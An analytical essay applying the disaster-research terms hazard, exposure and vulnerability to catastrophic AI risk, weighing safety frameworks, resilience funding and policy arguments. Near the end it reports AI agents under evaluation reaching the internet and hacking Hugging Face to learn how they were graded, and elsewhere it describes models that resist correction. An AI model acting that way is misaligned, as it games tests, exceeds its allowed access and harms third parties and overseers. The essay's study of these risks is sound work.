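# The Hazard and Vulnerability Distinction Applied to AI Catastrophe

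## Hazard, exposure and vulnerability in disaster research

In disaster research, a hazard is a possible source of harm, such as an active fault, and vulnerability is how prone people are to harm once the hazard reaches them. Suppose an earthquake shakes two towns of 10,000 people equally hard. In the first town, builders followed a seismic code, the hospital has its own generators, and ten people die. In the second, families live in unreinforced brick houses, the only hospital collapses, and 500 people die. A seismologist could not have predicted from the fault alone which town would lose more people.

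Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting breakdown of a society, have begun to borrow this vocabulary. They focus mostly on the counterpart of the fault, which is what AI models can do and tend to do. Some think the counterpart of the towns deserves much more attention. That dispute is hard to follow or settle without knowing what the borrowed terms mean and how well they apply to AI.

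### The terms

The standard definitions come from the United Nations, whose General Assembly adopted a common terminology for disaster work in February 2017. It defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that could kill or injure people, damage property or the environment, or disrupt a society and its economy. Specialists describe a hazard by its location, intensity, frequency and probability, and for a pathogen they add characteristics such as infectiousness and fatality rate. A hazard exists before anything happens, as a fault does before an earthquake. The earthquake is a "hazardous event", which is the occurrence of a hazard at a particular place and time.

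This definition counts human activity as a hazard. Dam failures, factory explosions and nuclear radiation are technological hazards, and a dangerous AI model fits easily among them. The terminology excludes armed conflict and other kinds of social instability that humanitarian and national law already cover. Disaster researchers therefore built their concepts mainly around sources of harm that have no intentions, and applying those concepts to terrorists or hostile states stretches them.

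Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other tangible assets in areas that a hazard can reach. The largest known tsunami, in Lituya Bay, Alaska, in 1958, did relatively little damage because there was little in the area to damage, according to *Risk*, a chapter of the 2019 global assessment by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR). The far smaller tsunamis of 2004 in the Indian Ocean and 2011 in Japan caused far greater losses.

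UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make people, communities or systems more susceptible to a hazard's effects. In the second town, the brick houses are a physical condition, and the poverty that kept families from replacing them is an economic one. *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, a chapter by Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues in the textbook *At Risk*, uses a broader definition that also includes how well a person or group can anticipate a hazard, cope with it and recover from it. Under that definition, a family that survives the earthquake but loses its tools and its only income is vulnerable, and will be more vulnerable to the next earthquake.

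The UN defines coping capacity as the ability to manage adverse conditions with available skills and resources. The term is most useful in a narrower sense, for the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock, such as ambulances, generators and people who know how to dig survivors out of collapsed buildings. Resilience covers a longer period and more of society. It is a society's ability to absorb shocks, recover from them and adapt. A town that rebuilds its brick houses in brick after an earthquake has recovered without adapting. Analysts disagree about whether capacity is a separate component of risk or simply the inverse of vulnerability, and a careless analyst can count the same hospital twice, once as added capacity and once as reduced vulnerability.

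Computer security specialists use "vulnerability" differently, to mean a bug that an attacker can exploit. "Software flaw" is a better name for the bug here, because a society full of flawed software may still be able to keep its hospitals open during an attack, which would make it less vulnerable in the disaster research sense.

### The risk equation

UNDRR's information site compresses the relation between the main terms into one line. Disaster risk, according to PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk* page, is a product:

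**risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability**

For the two towns, the multiplication can be literal. Suppose the hazard is the yearly probability of the earthquake, 1 in 100. Exposure is each town's 10,000 residents, and vulnerability is the fraction of them who would die in the earthquake, 0.1 per cent in the first town and 5 per cent in the second. The first town's risk is then 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.001, an average of 0.1 deaths a year, and the second town's is 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05, an average of 5. These averages are the expected harm, the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability (here the sum has one term, because there is only one kind of earthquake). Halving any factor halves the expected harm, so moving 5,000 people out of the second town would save as many lives, on average, as strengthening its houses enough to halve the death rate.

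Most uses of the formula are much looser than this. Wisner and colleagues write it as hazard times vulnerability, with exposure included rather than listed separately, and call it a "pseudo-equation". *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024), a chapter that applies the scheme to risks of human extinction, gives the three-part version with a note that it is "not a mathematically valid equation". The UN terminology defines risk as a "function" of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, without specifying the function's form.

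The caution is justified because much of what makes people vulnerable, such as distrust of the officials who issue warnings, has no natural scale from 0 to 1, and because the factors move together. The UN disaster office (UNISDR, 2015) observed that urbanisation, environmental degradation and climate change all shape hazards, so the natural and human parts of a flood are increasingly hard to separate. If paving over a valley puts more people in the path of the water and also makes the water rise faster, nobody can vary exposure while holding the hazard fixed, and we can no longer assume that halving one factor halves the risk.

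Even without numbers, multiplying the factors implies that risk is zero if any of them is zero. Wisner and colleagues state explicitly that a disaster requires both a hazard and a population vulnerable to it. But this is little help in setting priorities, since in practice no factor is zero and few can come close. Liu and colleagues use the notation even more freely, attaching "existential" first to the hazard, then to vulnerability and then to exposure, to suggest that a minor shock could bring down a civilisation that was already fragile enough. The notation makes this possibility easy to express but does not estimate its likelihood.

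The European Union's AI Act instead defines risk as a combination of only two components, the probability of harm and its severity. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, argue that this definition gives too little guidance on how to reduce a risk, and they propose hazard, exposure and vulnerability as a more detailed breakdown of the same quantity. The two-part definition is not wrong, but a regulator who knows only the severity cannot tell whether it is high because many people are exposed or because those exposed are easily harmed, and the two cases need different remedies.

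### From acts of God to social causes

On the older view, disasters were acts of God or nature, and people had no part in causing them. Some writers disagreed early on. After the 1755 earthquake destroyed Lisbon, Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote to Voltaire that the crowding of the city had added to the toll. In 1945 the American geographer Gilbert White wrote that floods may be acts of God, but flood losses are largely the work of man. White and other geographers then studied how people choose to live with floods, storms and droughts. In *The Environment As Hazard*, Ian Burton, Robert Kates and White treated natural hazards as extreme events that people make more dangerous by what they do or fail to do.

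Researchers in that tradition treated people mostly as decision-makers, who might judge badly but had options. A younger group of researchers replied that many victims had hardly any options. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner argued in a short *Nature* article, "Taking the naturalness out of natural disasters", that the growing vulnerability of populations, above all in poor countries, explained the rising number of disasters better than any change in nature did. Academics and development agencies received the article coolly, and many of them still thought disasters were inevitable.

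Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Wisner turned the argument into a textbook, *At Risk*, in 1994 and revised it in 2004. It compares expensive homes in the canyons of Los Angeles with shacks in Rio de Janeiro or Caracas, both of which heavy rain can wash away. The Californian executive chose the canyon for the view, can pay for engineering that makes a slide less likely, and has insurance. The slum dweller lives on the slope because work is within walking distance and rents elsewhere are too high, and may keep every possession in the house. Wisner and colleagues conclude that models of voluntary risk-taking, even those that allow for imperfect reasoning, do not describe the slum dweller's situation at all.

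Wisner and colleagues' general argument, like that of 1976, works by elimination. They report a consensus that earthquakes, eruptions, floods and cyclones had not become more frequent in recent decades, while losses and the number of great disasters had risen steeply. If the hazards were constant, they reason, something social must have changed. They concede that better reporting and governments' incentive to declare disasters to attract aid account for part of the rise, but they judge the trend too rapid for these explanations alone. The inference is reasonable for earthquakes but weaker for floods and storms now that the climate is changing. Even in the best case, it shows only that the combination of exposure and vulnerability has grown, perhaps mainly because more people own more things in dangerous places.

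The social view has since become official doctrine. PreventionWeb states that "There is no such thing as a natural disaster". Research funding has shifted more slowly. In 2019 UNDRR found that work on hazards still dominated research on risk worldwide. This reflects the earlier use of "hazard" and "disaster" as interchangeable terms and a preference for things that instruments can measure. The complaint that AI researchers study the hazard and neglect the society therefore has a precedent in disaster research, where the imbalance persisted decades after researchers accepted the social view in principle.

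### The pressure-and-release model

The best-known tool in *At Risk* is the pressure-and-release model, a diagram that resembles a nutcracker. One arm is the hazard, and the other is a chain of social causes that *At Risk* calls the progression of vulnerability. A disaster happens when both arms press at once on the people between them. The earthquake that struck Mexico City on 19 September 1985 illustrates each part of the model.

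The chain begins with root causes, which are often far from the disaster in time or place. They concern who holds power and resources in a society, and which political and economic ideas justify that arrangement. For Mexico City, Wisner and colleagues go back to 1521, when the Spanish defeated the Aztecs and decided to build what became the capital on the bed of a drained lake. Over the following centuries, the country's political and economic life became concentrated there, and people who wanted a share of it had to live on or near the old lakebed.

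The next part of the model is dynamic pressures, the processes that turn root causes into danger at a given time. The model lists seven global ones: population change, urbanisation, war, economic pressures such as foreign debt, the degradation of natural resources, global environmental change, and harmful trends in farming. Mexico City, for example, grew from about three million people in 1950 to about thirteen million in 1980. Builders put up tall blocks quickly, and inspection did not always keep pace. In the old centre, rents frozen by the government in the 1940s gave landlords little reason to repair their tenements.

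Those pressures produce unsafe conditions, the last link in the chain and the only one a visitor could see. These conditions can be physical, such as a dangerous site or a weak building, or economic or institutional, such as a household with no savings or a city without a rehearsed emergency plan. By 1985 central Mexico City had mid-rise buildings of doubtful strength on soft clay, crowded tenements in poor repair, and large public hospitals in the same area as the people who would need them.

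The hazard was an earthquake of magnitude 8.0 off the Pacific coast, more than 300 kilometres from Mexico City. A city on rock at that distance would probably have escaped with moderate damage. The lakebed clay under Mexico City amplified and prolonged the shaking, at close to the frequency at which buildings of about six to fifteen storeys naturally sway, and hundreds of them failed. At least 5,000 people died, and many estimates are higher. Two of the big public hospitals lost whole buildings with patients and staff inside, which reduced the city's coping capacity just when it was needed.

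In the pressure and release model, "release" means easing the pressures that combine to produce a disaster. Nobody can reduce the earthquake hazard, so the relief has to come from reducing vulnerability. This can begin at any link in the chain of causes behind vulnerability, but relief at the last link alone, unsafe conditions, may not last. Mexico City acted on unsafe conditions when it tightened its building rules within weeks of the 1985 earthquake and later installed an alarm that gives residents some seconds of warning before waves from the coast arrive. Moving people away from the dangerous ground would have addressed causes further up the chain, but large numbers of working-class survivors refused to be resettled on the outskirts because their homes gave them access to work. A plan that made them safer from earthquakes but took away their living would have left them vulnerable in another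 way.

The model has well-known limits, several of which its developers acknowledge. It describes causes without weighting them. Frozen rents, poor inspection, the growth of the city and the choice of site in 1521 all belong in the account of the 1985 earthquake, but the diagram does not show whether better inspection would have prevented a tenth of the deaths or most of them. Mexico's 1982 debt crisis could also be included, since foreign debt is on the model's list, though it is much harder to connect to any particular collapsed building. The model is useful as a checklist because it can accommodate every plausible cause, but it cannot rank them.

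The columns also overlap. Wisner and colleagues note that urbanisation and war appear both as root causes and as dynamic pressures, depending on how long ago they happened, and that the seven processes influence one another, which makes it hard to tell cause from consequence. The diagram is static. It shows the moment when the arms meet, but not how one household gets through the following year while its neighbours do not. The book addresses this with a second model, about people's access to the resources they make a living from.

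The lakebed is also hard to classify, because it can correctly be counted as either vulnerability or hazard. *At Risk* treats the siting of the city as a root cause of vulnerability. An engineer who maps seismic hazard would count the soft clay as part of the hazard, because it changes how hard the ground shakes at a given address.

### The terms applied to AI

For AI, the hazard is a model's dangerous capabilities and tendencies, together with the people who would misuse them. Exposure is the people and systems that the model, or a person using it, can reach. Vulnerability is how prone those people and systems are to harm once reached. Zanotti and colleagues apply the three components to AI in general and note that hazard is the most discussed. In one of their simple examples, a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs may be more accurate than a doctor but still miss some tumours,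 and those errors are the hazard.

Catastrophic risks from AI are commonly divided into misuse, accidents and loss of control. In misuse, a person intends harm and the model helps. In an accident, nobody intends harm, but the model errs or behaves in a way its operators failed to foresee. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

| | Misuse | Accident | Loss of control |
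|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard** | A model that can help plan a cyberattack, and people who would use it for one | A model that makes serious errors in a task such as balancing a power grid | Capable models that pursue aims nobody gave them and resist correction |
| **Exposure** | Hospitals and utilities whose computers an attacker can reach | Everyone who relies on the service the model runs | Networks, money and machinery that the models can reach |
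| **Vulnerability** | Unrepaired software flaws; no way to work offline | No human check; the same model in every control room | Weak controls on access; institutions that cannot function without the models |
| **Coping capacity** | Backups and staff who have practised restoring them | Engineers who can still run the grid by hand | Rehearsed means to isolate systems and keep essential services going |

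Of the three concepts, exposure changes most when applied to AI. The UN definition refers to hazard-prone areas, such as a floodplain that a planner can draw on a map, but exposure to a model that anyone can use over the internet isn't confined to an area. A hospital can become exposed through a network connection or a decision to let the model handle prescriptions, and such connections can multiply in months. Zanotti and colleagues point out that even a minimal hazard can mean a high risk when exposure is high. For example, an error rate that would do little harm in one clinic could harm many patients in a system that reads a whole country's scans.

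Loss of control fits the table least well. Its definition refers to coping capacity, because "no clear way to regain it" means that the usual means of response have failed or never existed. Two societies could face identical models, and only the one without a rehearsed means of isolating them would suffer a loss of control in the full sense. The term therefore describes partly an outcome and not just a hazard, much as "famine" describes a possible result of drought.

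Technological hazards also differ from geological ones in that some can be removed. Zanotti and colleagues observe that nobody can stop a volcano, so people can only reduce exposure and vulnerability, through measures such as building bans near the crater, shelters and evacuation plans. Several countries, however, removed the hazard of asbestos by banning it. Zanotti and colleagues add that reducing the hazard is often difficult for technologies too, and give carbon dioxide emissions as an example. AI could resemble either asbestos or carbon dioxide emissions in this respect. At the least, disaster researchers came to emphasize vulnerability while studying hazards that people mostly could not control, so that emphasis needs a new argument when the hazard is something that companies build.

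Exposure and vulnerability also have digital counterparts. Age limits on social networks reduce exposure, at least in principle. Antivirus software and spam filters reduce vulnerability, because malicious emails still exist and still arrive but do less harm.

### Where the line blurs

The same measure can easily be classified under different components of risk, as the screening of DNA orders shows. Some companies that make DNA for laboratories screen each order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of known dangerous pathogens and checking who the customer is. Suppose a person who wants to start an epidemic gets advice from an AI model and places an order, and the company refuses it. The refusal could be classified as reducing either the hazard or the vulnerability.

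A biosecurity officer could well say that DNA screening reduces the hazard. In UN terminology, biological hazards are pathogens and toxins, and their description includes their frequency and probability. Screening makes it less likely that the pathogen will ever exist. An analyst of AI risk could just as well say that screening reduces vulnerability. The model is as capable as before and the person as malicious, but a condition of the surrounding society has changed, because companies no longer sell dangerous DNA to strangers. The UN lists a lack of regulations among the underlying drivers of disaster risk, which are the processes that raise exposure and vulnerability or reduce capacity. A country without screening rules fits that description well.

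Neither the biosecurity officer nor the AI analyst is mistaken. A catastrophe of this kind is a chain that runs from the intention through the model's advice, the order, the pathogen and its release to the infections and the overcrowded hospitals. Once one link is called the hazard, every later link at which society could have stopped the harm counts as exposure, vulnerability or capacity. The officer treats the pathogen as the hazard, while the analyst treats the model and its user as the hazard. Disaster researchers face the same problem with natural hazards. The UN terminology notes that tsunamis are difficult to categorise, because an earthquake sets them off and they then become an ocean process. If the hazard is the model and the people who would misuse it, screening belongs under vulnerability, as do vaccines, hospital beds and the repair of software flaws.

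Liu and colleagues draw the line between hazard and vulnerability in a more surprising place, counting misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals diverge from human interests, as a vulnerability. They sort vulnerabilities into four kinds. Some come with existence itself, such as the human need for food and air. Others arise by omission, as when nobody builds a defence against asteroids, or by negligence, as when the whole world relies on computer chips with the same defect. The fourth kind is intended, meaning that somebody maintains the vulnerability on purpose. Their most persuasive example of this kind is keeping nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning that might be false. A state that does this knowingly accepts a greater chance of accidental war because the readiness is supposed to deter its enemies. They list misaligned AI in the same category.

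The classification is odd by the chapter's own definitions, under which a hazard is the external source of peril and a vulnerability is a weakness within human systems. A misaligned AI that acts against people looks like a source of peril, and hardly anyone maintains misalignment on purpose, as a general staff maintains its launch posture. The most charitable reading is that developers intentionally build a technology they know may escape their control, for the sake of its benefits, and that their willingness to do so is a weakness of the society that permits it. However, the chapter does not apply this reading consistently. It also lists AI in its table of exposures, beside nuclear power and synthetic biology, as something that societies set up for other purposes and that leaves them exposed, and again among the technologies whose creation directly poses existential hazards.

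Part of this is loose drafting, but there is also a real difficulty. Unlike an earthquake fault, which is external to the town above it, AI models are part of the societies they might harm, because people design them, pay for them and build them into hospitals and banks. When a hospital buys a model to do its scheduling, that single purchase creates a new hazard, a new exposure and eventually a new vulnerability. The model's errors are the hazard, the patients are exposed to them, and the hospital becomes vulnerable after a few years, when no one on the staff remembers how to do the scheduling by hand.

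Whether a measure is classed as reducing the hazard or the vulnerability affects how spending is counted. Liu and colleagues also count people who wish to destroy humanity as a vulnerability, whereas the definition given above treats would-be attackers as part of the hazard. That difference alone moves most police and intelligence work from one category to the other. Someone who finds that nearly all spending on AI safety goes to the hazard may get a different answer after reclassifying DNA screening and counter-terrorism. A government choosing between paying for DNA screening and paying for stronger safeguards on models needs to estimate how much harm each would prevent for the money, without counting the same prevented epidemic in both estimates. It can do this without settling the classification first.

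## The case that AI risk analysis gives too little weight to vulnerability

People who say that AI risk analysis gives too much weight to the hazard may mean that researchers study societies too little, that funders spend too little on protecting them, or that the emphasis leads to bad decisions. Each of these can be true without the others. Researchers might ignore hospitals while governments spend heavily on them as part of public health. Even if research and funding both fell short, restraining models would still be the right priority if protecting societies cost far more per life saved. The evidence is good for the complaint about research, ambiguous for the one about funding, and mixed for the one about decisions.

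### Too little analysis

Liu and colleagues make the broadest argument that researchers have looked for sources of risk in too few places, in a chapter first published as a journal article in 2018. They accept that some hazards would be enough on their own to destroy civilisation, but argue that smaller shocks could also destroy it if they arrived over decades in a world with brittle infrastructure and distrusted institutions. They call these slower routes "boring apocalypses".

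They found that AI risk research focused mostly on the technology itself: whether AI could rapidly improve itself, when it would match humans, and how to keep its goals aligned with human interests. Their counterexample is a surveillance system far short of superintelligence. It might help the police catch someone engineering a pandemic. It might also help a totalitarian regime identify exactly whom to arrest, or reveal where a nuclear power hides its missiles, which would weaken deterrence. The harm it does depends largely on who governs and how states have arranged their weapons, which can't be learned by testing the system itself.

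Their four kinds of vulnerability are meant to show where law and policy could help. They expect little from either against *ontological* vulnerability, which comes with existence itself. *Passive* vulnerabilities result from omission. They include a public that dismisses disaster scenarios as science fiction ("Terminator headlines"), and such a public is unlikely to press its government to prepare for dangerous AI. *Active* vulnerabilities result from negligence and include computer chips with the Spectre and Meltdown flaws. An AI model skilled at exploiting such flaws could reach a large part of the world's computers at once. *Intended* vulnerabilities include flaws in critical infrastructure software that intelligence services find and sometimes keep secret, hoping to use them against rivals. An attacker with an AI model could then rediscover these flaws.

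The claim that a catastrophe does not require an overwhelming hazard is plausible, but Liu and colleagues support it mainly with histories of collapsed civilisations, and they do not estimate how well those histories apply to a connected world. They also make an exception for a few hazards so large that vulnerability hardly matters. Their argument justifies more research on vulnerability, but it does not establish how much more.

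In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who both worked at university centres for the study of human extinction, argue that their field's dominant approach "equates risk with hazard" and ignores decades of progress in risk assessment elsewhere. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) breaks risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, where response covers the dangers that people create by trying to reduce a risk. Extinction researchers tend instead to pick a few hazards, including AI, and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp call that question naive. They would ask how much a given event raises the chance of extinction in a world with particular weaknesses. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption near vital cables and shipping lanes might do more damage than its size suggests, but a list of supervolcanoes would leave it out.

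Cremer and Kemp also give one of the few figures on the subject, a comparison of citation counts. In May 2021, the two papers in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while the article by Liu and colleagues had 24. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it does favor Bostrom's papers, which were published sixteen and five years earlier. Still, such a wide gap is consistent with their claim that hardly anyone had taken up the alternative.

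Cremer and Kemp's explanation for the imbalance is weaker. They suspect that researchers see dangerous technologies as inevitable and therefore see no point in trying to reduce people's exposure to them. But if a technology is inevitable, there should be more reason to reduce exposure to it, just as a town that cannot stop the sea has reason to build a wall. Cremer and Kemp's preferred remedies also include bans and moratoria on dangerous technologies, which reduce the hazard, and they cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification as a precedent. A person can therefore agree with them that the analysis gives too little weight to vulnerability and still put most effort into restraining AI.

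Zanotti and colleagues observe that writers on AI often mention vulnerability but seldom investigate it. They use everyday systems to show what an analyst misses by looking only at the hazard. Software that recommends videos or products seems harmless compared with a system that selects military targets, but it influences nearly everyone who uses the large online platforms, so small harms from manipulation or addiction add up. Social robots in care homes reach few people and seldom hurt anyone physically, but the concern is that the residents are old and easily deceived. None of these harms is a catastrophe, so the examples show that distinguishing hazard, exposure and vulnerability is useful for ordinary risks, while applying the distinction to extreme risks remains an analogy.

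Their discussion of general-purpose models is more relevant to catastrophe. They call large language models "multi-hazard systems" because the same model can misdiagnose a patient, mispredict a market or help write malicious software, and its developers cannot list every use in advance. A company cannot design a safeguard against a misuse nobody has thought of, but it can limit how many people have the model while it watches what happens, which reduces exposure to all the unforeseen hazards together. Zanotti and colleagues acknowledge that some harms appear only when millions of people use a system, so a small trial may miss them and a large one is itself dangerous.

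The same reasoning supports work to reduce vulnerability, and may be the best argument for it. A hospital that can run for two weeks without its computers is safer against a criminal attack, a malfunctioning model and a failed software update, whether or not anyone predicted which would happen.

### What safety frameworks measure

The complaint about research would matter less if AI companies considered society's vulnerability when deciding whether a model is safe to release. They rely mainly on frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a developer commits to adding safeguards once its models reach certain capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks models' capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches "High" in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches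 "Critical" also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similarly built around "critical capability levels", and its September 2025 version added one for harmful manipulation.

These are measurements of the hazard, and their assumptions about society are mostly unstated. One of OpenAI's tests for the High level in cybersecurity is whether a model can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Meta's February 2025 framework used a stricter test, whether a model could compromise a fully patched corporate network that follows best practice. A model that fails both tests might still be able to shut down a small-town hospital that runs ten-year-old software. The thresholds also stay the same if hospitals become more or less secure. None of the three documents ties a threshold to a measurement of how well hospitals, laboratories or power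 companies would withstand an attack.

The EU's AI Act goes slightly further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a crude measure of hazard. But regulators may also designate a model because of its reach, which is a measure of exposure, and the Act presumes a high impact on the European market when at least 10,000 registered businesses have access to the model. Companies that signed the Act's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, also committed to tracking and reporting serious incidents, which could eventually show where societies are weakest.

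AI companies can reasonably defend assessing their models' capabilities but not society's vulnerability to them. OpenAI can test its own model, but it has no authority to inspect a hospital's backups, and a threshold that depended on the state of every hospital would be hard to apply and easy to manipulate. However, no public body assesses society's vulnerability to AI either. A proposed Societal Capacity Assessment Framework would begin to fill this gap by measuring how prepared societies are as well as what models can do.

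### Too little money

Companies and governments have announced very little funding for resilience to AI compared with the amount invested in AI. By the beginning of 2026, OpenAI had committed $50 million to initiatives such as AI literacy and economic opportunity, and Anthropic had committed $10 million to research and policy ideas on AI's economic impact. The UK's AI Security Institute had set aside up to £4 million for small grants to projects that safeguard societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI had created a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. Together these come to about $67 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of the $33.9 billion privately invested in generative AI in 2024.

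The 0.2 per cent figure leaves out the largest pledge, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Counting all of it raises the figure to 74 per cent, but the pledge is spread over an unstated number of years and goes to causes that include medical research as well as technical solutions to AI resilience. Neither figure therefore means much.

Both sides of the comparison have since grown. In March 2026 the foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programmes, including AI resilience. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offers up to $100 million in credits for using its Mythos model to find and repair flaws in important software, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. That is more than the earlier total of $67 million, although the credits cost Anthropic less than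 their list price. Meanwhile, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were planning more than $600 billion of capital spending for 2026, most of it for AI.

Even an accurate ratio of data-centre spending to resilience funding would not prove that the money is misallocated. Companies build data centres to earn revenue, so resilience funding is better compared with spending on making models safer, which is also a very small part of the total. Much of the spending that would protect people from AI is also not labelled as AI spending. Organisations worldwide spend more than $200 billion a year on information security, and governments stockpile vaccines for reasons that long predate language models. A funder also needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve if spent on model safety or on resilience, and totals don't show this.

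*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) compares work on AI models to cutting carbon emissions, and work on society to adapting to a warmer climate. It cites an OECD estimate that 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation, but that estimate covers only money that rich countries provide or mobilise for poorer ones, not all climate spending. The paper also says that efforts to address the risks of advanced AI focus mostly on the models, but it gives no figures for this. The right share for adaptation in climate spending does not carry over to AI, because the two problems have different costs.

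The economic argument is stronger than the argument from ratios. When a hospital keeps a spare generator or a company repairs widely used software, many of the benefits go to other people, so each has reason to spend less than would be best for everyone. But AI developers bear only some of the cost of the harm their models might do, so they also have reason to spend too little on making models safe. The argument implies too little spending on both reducing vulnerability and making models safe, but it doesn't establish which shortage is worse.

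### Wrong conclusions about what to do

Liu and colleagues fear that attention to the hazard can produce safety that is "merely symbolic". A government unwilling to make difficult reforms might subsidise technical research on AI safety, announce that it has dealt with the danger, and leave its institutions as fragile as before. They give no example of this happening. The opposite evasion seems just as easy, since a government reluctant to offend AI companies could fund a public awareness campaign and claim that it had made society resilient.

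The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable, mainly by their technical features and broad area of use. In *AI Risk Assessment* (2024), Novelli, Casolari and colleagues call this a static view of risk because it treats sources of hazard, the vulnerability of the people affected and the values at stake separately, ignoring how they combine. Zanotti and colleagues mention that a medical device counts as high-risk however people use it, while a smartwatch that poses similar risks may not, because the law treats it as a lifestyle gadget.

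Novelli and colleagues would assess specific scenarios instead of broad categories, using the IPCC's four determinants, the factors that drive each one, and the effects of risks from other sectors. They would then weigh the burden of a rule against the values it protects. They propose three uses for this method. Regulators could adopt it when writing the standards that implement the Act. A company could use it to contest a "high-risk" label by showing that the risk in its setting is insignificant. Organisations that deploy high-risk systems could build their own risk management around it. The second use would loosen regulation, because assessing vulnerability sometimes shows that the people exposed to a system are in little danger.

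For catastrophic risk, the most important argument about decisions comes from Bernardi and colleagues and concerns diffusion, the spread of a capability to more and more users. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing by one estimate, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. As a given level of ability becomes cheaper, rules that once applied to a handful of companies have to apply to hundreds of organisations and eventually to private individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues think would be impractical and undesirable.

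Safeguards weaken as well. Some developers release models without them. If a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) can be downloaded, small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards. Weights also leak, as Llama's did within a week of Meta offering them to researchers. So for any fixed capability, controlling the model prevents less harm over time, and the rest of society has to prevent more.

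Bernardi and colleagues call that second part *adaptation*, which means reducing the harm from a capability while holding fixed which capabilities exist and who has them. It can act at several points. A company whose staff receive convincing fraudulent emails written with AI can avoid some attacks by hiding staff contact details, defend against others by training people to spot them, and limit the damage by planting false documents among its confidential ones. Adaptation also preserves benefits that restrictions remove. Removing virology from a model's knowledge may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and scientists working on disease.

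The cost figures show that control over older capabilities is eroding, but not that control over the newest ones is, since the most advanced models have become more expensive to train and few companies can afford them. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that rules aimed at the strongest current models may remain feasible. Controlling the newest models then provides time to prepare, and its value depends on how long the control lasts and whether anyone uses that time. Someone could also accept the whole argument and conclude that companies should not create the most dangerous capabilities at all, since this would prevent them from spreading.

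In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that the primary defences against misuse must lie outside the model, even when only one company has it. Whether a request is harmful often depends on context that the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work against the fraudster whoever wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research "focuses heavily on harmful capabilities" and that researchers know strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI.

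Narayanan and Kapoor put resilience at the centre of policy, and they sort the measures by how well each would work if they are wrong about AI. Protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems should help however AI develops. They expect promoting competition and the open release of models to strengthen defenders if AI is a normal technology, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Because these policies can increase the hazard while reducing vulnerability, a government has to decide which worries it more. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

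They make that decision by favoring policies that people with very different beliefs could accept, rather than by estimating expected harm. They think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no record of similar events and no precise model to calculate from. Their approach works well for early warning systems. It gives much less guidance on open models, because whether a policy looks protective or reckless depends on what people believe about superintelligence.

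A year later, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan defended the position against the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify banning some products. They put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If restrictions can delay public access by only a few months, they argue, the urgent task is to prepare schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies for when that access comes. They allow that restrictions may help in the short run. Governments neglect resilience, they say, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, all of which the US federal government finds difficult, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and the burden falls on the firms that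 created the risk. This explains the neglect well, but it also counts against their policy, because resilience that depends on competent government will be weak in places that lack it.

Events in 2026 challenged another part of Kapoor and Narayanan's view. Their 2025 essay had called catastrophic misalignment speculative and argued that badly behaved systems would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted them with important ones. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), published in September, discusses a series of failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Kapoor and Narayanan present their response as a middle ground between the cybersecurity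 and AI safety communities. The incident partly supports both sides. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped the agents, which supports the case for resilience, but the agents did their damage during a test, the stage at which Kapoor and Narayanan had expected developers to catch such behaviour safely.

Even some people who take human extinction from AI seriously are concerned about society's vulnerability. Gabe and Shimi (2026), for example, argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that the trouble with new technologies comes from a society that can no longer reliably absorb the shocks they bring.

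### An AI-enabled attack on hospitals

The pressure-and-release model, which traces a disaster from unsafe conditions back to their root causes, shows what an analysis centred on vulnerability would add in practice. For example, a criminal gang might use an AI agent to lock the computers of a regional hospital group and demand a ransom.

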